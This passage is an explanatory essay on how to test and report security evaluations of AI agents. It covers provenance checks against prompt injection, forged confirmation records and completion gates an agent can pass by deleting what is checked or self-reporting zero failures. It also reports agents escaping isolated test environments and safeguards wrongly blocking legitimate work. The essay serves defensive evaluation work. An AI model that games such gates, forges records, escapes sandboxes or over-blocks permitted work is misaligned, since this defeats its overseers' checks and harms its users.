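In the BrowseSafe-Bench tests, an action counted as harmful if it would change something without a recorded confirmation, and as legitimate if it had one. PPMF decides such cases by checking for a confirmation, so the zeros were to be expected from a correct program. The tests are therefore good evidence that the program follows its rule, but little evidence about whether the rule covers every harmful action.

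A harder set of tests was designed to make PPMF match an action to the wrong note. In some cases, the user had confirmed something unrelated, and in others only part of a web address or account matched. PPMF blocked all 50 harmful actions and allowed all 50 legitimate ones. With so few cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for such attacks is 5.8%.

Xu and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.5% for the 629 harmful cases from AgentDojo runs, and state that it applies to the distribution they tested. They base their broader claim on the system's design. The language model can't raise a trust level, PPMF always uses the least trusted relevant source, and every high-risk action needs a confirmation. So an external note can't authorise a high-risk action by itself, however an attacker words it. This argument is a proof sketch that assumes the source labels, confirmations and risk labels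 are genuine and that PPMF matches notes to actions correctly.

Actions that the rule allows can still cause harm. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that several low-risk actions could together cause serious damage. They also rely on other defences to stop attacks that trick the user into giving a real confirmation. A confirmation shows only that the user agreed to an action, which may still be unwise. If a convincing email persuades the user that the cleaner now uses account 5512, they may confirm the payment, and PPMF will allow it.

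### What happens when the records are missing or false

When Xu and colleagues removed the source labels from 20% of records, PPMF still blocked every attack but allowed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. It treats a record without a source label as unknown, so an attacker who can only delete records can disrupt the agent's work but can't make a payment.

False records are more dangerous. When the researchers forged 10% of confirmation labels, the attack success rate rose from 0 to 8.8%, with a reported variation of 1.6 percentage points. Yin cites the 8.8% figure, and the appendix confirms it. When the researchers instead labelled 10% of actions as harmless reading, 11.2% of attacks succeeded.

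Relabelling 10% of external sources as user history did not change the attack success rate, because high-risk actions need a confirmation and user history isn't enough to authorize them. But that rate counts only high-risk actions. Under PPMF's rules, the false label could still let a stranger's text direct the agent to a saved workflow or an account page.

The researchers chose to forge 10% of the labels, and the attack success rate was close to that share, at 8.8%, as one would expect if almost every forged confirmation let an attack through. This rate doesn't estimate how often real attackers would succeed. PPMF can't tell a forged confirmation from a genuine one, so an attacker who could forge them freely would forge one for every attack. Xu and colleagues report no test with a larger share, but given PPMF's design, the success rate would probably rise towards the level without PPMF.

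### Was the forgery a missed attack path?

Yin gives this result as an example of the completeness blind spot, writing that "the un-enumerated forgery is invisible to it by construction". On this reading, PPMF's perfect score was like a substitution check that approves a = 2 and never tests a = 0.

Xu and colleagues state in their threat model that forged platform records would break the protection. They measured the effect of such forgery and labelled it "outside threat model". PPMF followed its rule, which is to allow an action with a matching confirmation. The testers had not overlooked the attack, which succeeded because the assumption that platform records are genuine was false.

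Yin is right that the perfect score alone is no evidence about forgery. A reader who saw only the zeros could easily overestimate PPMF, just as a customer could misread the claim that seL4 is "proven confidential". But the two gaps need different remedies.

Suppose PPMF's program ignored letters at the end of account numbers. A user's confirmation for account 5512B would then also allow a payment to account 5512A. All the records would be genuine, but the program would break its own rule. Testing similar account numbers or carefully reading the code that compares them could reveal the fault. The developers would then correct the program and add the case to their tests.

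PPMF could pass a million tests with genuine records and still accept a forged confirmation. If the developers added one to the tests, PPMF would fail, but they couldn't fix this by changing how it compares accounts, because a perfect forgery contains the same information as a genuine record. They have to stop attackers from creating forgeries, or give PPMF a way to check where each record came from.

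Xu and colleagues recommend logs that nobody can alter later, signed confirmations tied to a particular user and target, and checks on how tools label their actions. The owner then needs evidence that these protections work. Testers could, for example, try to write to the log without permission, but a clean result would show only that the attempts they made had failed.

Many security tests assume that the test environment is isolated, but in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left environments thought to be isolated.

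### Patches that block the demonstrated attack

A company that learns of a working attack often requires a patch to block it before release. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, built a system, BugStone-E2E, that finds flaws in software, tries to exploit them and writes patches. A patch has to pass a test with three steps:

1. The exploit works on the original program.
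2. The exploit fails on the patched program.
3. The exploit works again after the system removes the patch.

Without the third step, the system might approve a patch when the exploit had failed for another reason, such as a broken test environment.

BugStone-E2E wrote patches for 23 flaws, and all 23 passed. This is good evidence that each patch blocks the demonstrated exploit. Wu and colleagues state that passing doesn't show that a repair is complete, that it leaves other functions intact, or that the program's maintainers would accept it. Only 11 of the flaws were in an independent project, and the other 12 came from two small exercises. The results also come from the AI agent's own record, which the researchers did not check by rerunning the tests.

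For example, suppose a program puts a file name into an operating system command. In the demonstrated exploit, the file name contains a semicolon, and the computer runs the text after it as a new command. A patch that rejects semicolons passes all three steps, but other special characters may have the same effect. A better patch stops any part of a file name from running as a command, but the three-step test gives both patches the same score.

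### Releases that depend on a clean scan

A company might also require that a scanner find no flaws before a release. Wu and colleagues tested their scanner on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, in which people later found 21 vulnerabilities. The scanner uses fixed rules to select suspicious places in the code, and then a language model examines them. Over ten runs, the model reported four of the 21 at least once, and a typical run found only one.

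More runs could not have found most of the others, because only five of the 21 ever reached the model. The scanner's rules never selected 14, eight of them because it had no rule for that type of weakness, and a filter removed another two. The ten runs reported 243 different places in the code, and a statistical estimate put the total the scanner could report at about 302. Wu and colleagues point out that this figure is not an estimate of how many vulnerabilities Pillow has.

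Several scanners together find more vulnerabilities than one, but they can share the same gaps. Researchers compared five setups on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL, using 64 vulnerabilities that later releases had fixed. The best setup found 33, and all five together found 43. Of the 21 that all five missed, four were in parts of the code that no scanner could read. In another, the library could reuse a value that should be different for each message, as in the WPA2 attack. A scanner that looks for dangerous operations one at a time can miss this flaw because it only appears across several messages. The comparison covers only one library, so the five setups may rank differently on other software.

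### Scoring a gate on planted defects

An owner can also test a release gate by planting defects and counting how many it approves. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) did this in *Bounded Loops* for gates that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. They broke finished work in known ways and submitted it to the gates, so they knew the defects were there without relying on the gates' verdicts.

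They also tried to keep the defects independent of the gates. A program with no access to the gates introduced some of the defects. For subtler ones, five AI models received a description of the task's purpose and wrote faulty versions of the work.

The gates approved none of 209 damaged pieces of work, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of wrong approvals. Bhardwaj and colleagues then planted a new kind of defect without changing the gates, and the gates wrongly approved 23.3% of the work with these defects.

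The earlier figure was zero because the researchers had used the same collection of defects to find and repair weaknesses in the gates until the gates could catch everything in it. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore describe the zero as a sign that they had exhausted the collection, not as a measure of the gates' quality. The 23.3% is also specific to these gates and that kind of defect.

If a gate approves faulty work 23.3% of the time, an agent that can resubmit after each rejection has a 73% chance of approval within five independent attempts, even if it does not intend to deceive the gate.

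By planting defects, Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 gates in their own published collection that a worker could satisfy by removing the thing to be checked. All 47 had passed review. For example, a gate that rejects a document if any of its citations is false will approve a document with no citations. Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations but searched only for the names of law reports on its list, so it approved an invented citation to an unlisted report without examining it.

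The planted defects were in the work being checked, so they could not reveal gates that rely on information from the party they are checking. For example, a gate might require that all tests have passed but read the number of failures from a report that the agent wrote. If the agent writes "0", the gate will approve the work. Later reviewers, AI agents that hadn't written the code, found three such gates by inspecting the system. PPMF avoids this mistake by taking its labels from the surrounding software instead of the agent's notes, so its protection depends on keeping those labels genuine.

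## What should an evaluator report, and when should a gate approve a release?

A team sends 520 attacks to a security gate, and the gate blocks all of them. The team could describe this result in many ways, from "none of these attacks worked" to "no attack exists". The table lists some of these claims, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What the team needs besides 520 blocked attacks |
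|---|---|
| None of these attacks worked | A reliable way to recognise a success |
| Fewer than 0.57% of attacks from this source would work, at 95% confidence | Independent draws from a source the team has described |
| The gate is probably safe enough | Stated success rates for safe and unsafe gates, and a prior |
| Fewer than a stated share of attacks in real use would work | A limit on how far real attacks differ from the tested ones |
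| A skilled attacker would probably fail | Failed campaigns by attackers who adapt, and their record against weak and safe systems |
| No attack within the threat model would work | A proof, or a test of every case |
| No attack exists | No evidence is enough, because an attack may break an assumption nobody wrote down |

Even the first claim can be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the definition of a success from the judge, usually a person or a program, that applies it. A definition can be precise but useless. Their deliberately silly example counts an answer as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge can also misapply a good definition. If it detects only half of the successful attacks, the 95% upper bound on the success rate after 520 trials with no detected success is 1.15% instead of 0.57%.

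How much a team may claim also depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur calculates that if an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, a clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts justifies cutting the odds that the model is unsafe by more than a factor of ten. Kaur considers this a stronger claim than any in the safety documents AI companies now publish with their models. If the rate is one in 10,000, the company may claim only that the rate is below one in 174, and Kaur thinks it should publish that bound instead of reporting that it saw no harmful outputs.

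### What the report should contain

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a company would fill in for each model and each category of harm. The six entries below matter most for interpreting a clean result. They describe an invented test of an AI agent that handles email.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker can send emails to the agent but can't change its records or log in as the user |
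| Trial unit | One email, sent to a fresh copy of the agent |
| Exact counts | 0 successes in 520 trials, with one reply per trial |
| Dependence between trials | 52 templates with ten variants each, and a correlation of 0.1 |
| Known weak system | The same emails succeeded 140 times against the agent without its gate |
| Held-out attack family | 0 successes in 60 emails with instructions hidden in images, which the developers had never used |

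Readers can use the threat model to see which attacks the test ignored, such as a stolen password. They also need the trial unit to know whether the 520 emails were separate trials or steps in one expert's campaign, which would count as a single trial.

The reader can use the entry on dependence to correct the bound. In this example, the effective sample size gives an upper bound of about 1.1%. The kind of model Kaur prefers, in which the success rate varies between templates, gives about 0.8%.

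The unprotected agent is the positive control, and the 140 successes against it show that the emails can do harm. The held-out family's bound is 4.9%, much looser than the main test's 0.57%, because the family contains only 60 emails. A reader who expects attackers to try something new should give the 4.9% more weight.

Kaur writes that a laboratory already has all the data it needs to fill in the template. This seems too optimistic for one field, the rate at which the attacks succeed against a system that is safe enough, because Kaur admits elsewhere that this rate is hard to estimate.

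A company could also fill in every field honestly and still mislead readers by repeating a test until no attack gets through. A system that lets through one attack in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing a test of 520 attacks, and an 84% chance of passing at least one of two such tests. Kaur therefore wants companies to register their sampling plan and release criteria before they test. Independent bodies would keep some test sets secret so developers couldn't train their systems to pass them.

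### An audit of nine public disclosures

Kaur looked for these details in nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published about their models between 2023 and 2025. Only one result for a yes/no measure of harm came with an exact numerator and denominator. Kaur doesn't identify it, but Anthropic's figure of four prompts in 328 for Claude 2 would qualify. None of the documents described the dependence between trials.

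A reader can't interpret even a 0% attack success rate without knowing how many attacks the evaluator ran, because 0% is much weaker evidence after ten attacks than after 2,100.

Kaur calls the audit preliminary and plans to publish the details separately. The newest of the nine documents dates from May 2025, so the audit is not evidence about how companies reported their tests in 2026.

### When to approve a release

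An owner who has to decide on a release can make two mistakes: releasing an unsafe system or delaying a safe one. On average, releasing costs the probability that the system is unsafe times the cost of a wrong release. Waiting costs the probability that it is safe times the cost of an unnecessary delay. The owner should approve the release if the first amount is no larger than the second, which means

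P(unsafe) / P(safe) ≤ cost of delay / cost of wrong release

If releasing an unsafe system does 100 times as much harm as a delay, the odds that the system is unsafe must be no higher than 1 to 100 for approval, which is a probability of just under 1%.

Suppose the owner starts with even odds. The test then has to divide the odds by at least 100. Kaur compares an unsafe system, which fails at rate p, with an acceptable one, which fails at half that rate. A run of n clean trials multiplies the odds by ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))^n, so the owner needs

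n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))

which is about 9.2/p. The last column of the table shows how many trials the owner would need if the acceptable system never failed.

| Failure rate of an unsafe system | Clean trials needed (acceptable rate is half) | Clean trials needed (acceptable rate is zero) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 915 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 9,204 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 92,097 | 46,050 |

The assumed acceptable rate therefore changes the answer by at most a factor of two here, while the failure rate of an unsafe system changes it a hundredfold.

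The 520 clean trials don't justify a release under Kaur's assumptions, even at a failure rate of 0.01. They reduce even odds that the system is unsafe to about 1 to 14, or a 7% chance. An owner who had good reason to put that chance at 10% before the test would need only 478 trials, so 520 would be enough. An owner who began at 90% would need 1,351. Two people can therefore agree on the test result and the costs but disagree about the release, so a company should publish the prior and the cost ratio along with the counts.

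Kaur uses a cost ratio of 100 for all three failure rates. That ratio suits a theft that does all its damage in one successful attack. For small accidents, the total damage depends on how often they happen, so a system that fails a hundred times less often does about a hundredth of the damage. The ratio would then fall from 100 to 1, and an owner with even odds could release the system without any test.

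The rule also applies to tests by skilled attackers. The illustrative team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. Three independent failed campaigns by that team would satisfy an owner who began with even odds that the system was safe and a cost ratio of 100.

### When the owner can't run enough trials

For some harms, no practical test is large enough for clean results to certify the system. Kaur's template has a field where the company should say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

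The company can sometimes make the test more sensitive by counting a more frequent event, such as the email agent opening an attacker's link, even if no data leaks. If this happens ten times as often as a leak, the test needs about a tenth as many trials. But the owner then has to know that leaks happen only through opened links, since an attack that leaks data by another route wouldn't appear in the count.

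Another option is to limit the damage a wrong release can do, for example by capping the agent's spending at €50 a day. This reduces the number of trials needed, but slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the cost ratio. At a failure rate of 0.001 and even odds, cutting the ratio from 100 to 10 only halves the number of trials, from 9,204 to 4,602.

Monitoring can reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. If the company closes an account after 20 blocked attacks, the chance falls to 2% per account. The company then has to stop the attacker from opening new accounts.

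Restricting access before a wide release gives a company time to find problems while few people can cause or suffer harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that a limited number of employees used. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. But a small group of employees may not try what an outside attacker would.

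A gate can also deny everything by default and allow only listed actions. If the list is short and the gate's decision depends on nothing else, testers can try every case, as with the agent that could make only 72 different requests. For a larger system, the owner may be able to prove properties of the part that a formal model can describe, such as which program can reach the payment records. The rest still needs the other protections. For serious errors that nobody can express formally, Yin recommends human review and a clear label for the remaining risk.

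### Testing the edge of a claim

Yin offers a five-item checklist for anyone who deploys a checker:

1. State the property and the scope within which the checker can decide it.
2. Identify who wrote the condition it checks. If the language model under test wrote it, escalate the matter at once.
3. Declare whether a pass means correctness or completeness.
4. Decide what happens to an input outside the scope.
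5. Name what audits the checker, and what that audit relies on.

People can easily forget the fourth item, because a checker that ignores an input may appear to have approved it. Yin built a gate for print files that avoids this problem by marking skipped checks as skipped and not counting them as passes. The gate can also pass a file, fail it, or send it to a person. It measures properties such as resolution but leaves questions of taste to a person.

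The first item requires a scope that people can check before the test. To check whether the stated scope is accurate, Yin recommends *boundary probes*, which are difficult cases just outside the scope, where the guarantee should fail. If nobody can write such a case, the scope may be too vague to test.

For the agent with 72 possible requests, a tester could try a thirteenth action, a fourth kind of user, or a request with a blank approval field. The gate should refuse all of these. If it allows the thirteenth action, the results for the 72 requests are still correct, but they don't cover everything the agent can do. Boundary probes are also a sample, so they can find an unlisted request that the gate allows, but they can't show that it refuses all the others. To show that, someone would have to inspect the code that refuses unlisted requests.

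### How OpenAI described its decisions in 2026

OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra, a language model it released in September 2026, show how one developer words release decisions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that, after internal tests, OpenAI said "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". OpenAI calls a model's cyber capabilities "critical" if the model, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

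The wording is careful because OpenAI did not assume that work was safe just because nobody had proved it dangerous. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and on 18 August it wrote that many of these workloads were still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) would also wait for "more evidence of alignment".

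Further tests had settled the question by 1 September, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the critical threshold. Examples can establish this kind of claim because it is only about what the model can do. The decision to release Astra depended on a harder claim, that the safeguards would keep people from misusing that ability.

OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and cites much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the strongest cyber capabilities. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate work as misuse and interrupt it, even work unrelated to security.

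These decisions follow OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify a failure rate, prior or cost ratio, so an outsider who disagreed with the release couldn't tell from the rule whether they disagreed about the evidence or about how much risk to accept.

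OpenAI has since begun to ask for more explicit arguments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documents before any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

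Some of OpenAI's guidelines are specific enough for an outsider to check, given access. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that several senior managers would review each safety case and that any of them could veto the training run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says that developers should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level that blocks further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't determine when a company may release a model.

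By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before outside release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolated environments. It also uses several layers of protection so that one failure need not cause harm. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. Testing each layer alone can't distinguish these cases, so testers also have to attack the layers together.

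### Would a strict standard block every release?

If a company had to show that no attack exists, it could never release anything. Kaur's decision rule is less strict but can still require too many trials. With even odds, a cost ratio of 100 and a failure rate of one in 100,000, it requires 921,028 clean trials, but Kaur assumes an evaluator could run at most 100,000.

A company that can't show that an email agent is safe can often narrow the claim. For example, it may be able to show that the agent can't pay anyone outside a list of ten suppliers. A narrow claim can still support a safety case, which is an argument that a system is acceptable in a particular context. But the released agent must have the same restriction, because the proof doesn't apply to a version that can pay anyone.

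Narrowing is much harder for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for different tasks. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement while under pressure to let development continue, so Westover expects that the reviews would probably fail to stop dangerous releases and would give them a stamp of approval. Westover also sees a risk that such a system could pause development for too long, but considers it a smaller problem.

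A narrow claim with published counts would make such approval harder to give without good reason, because outsiders could see what the evidence doesn't cover. It wouldn't answer another of Westover's objections, that a release gate does nothing about a model stolen before release. Westover prefers limits that don't depend on judging each model's safety, such as barring companies from using a model for AI research until six months after they make it.
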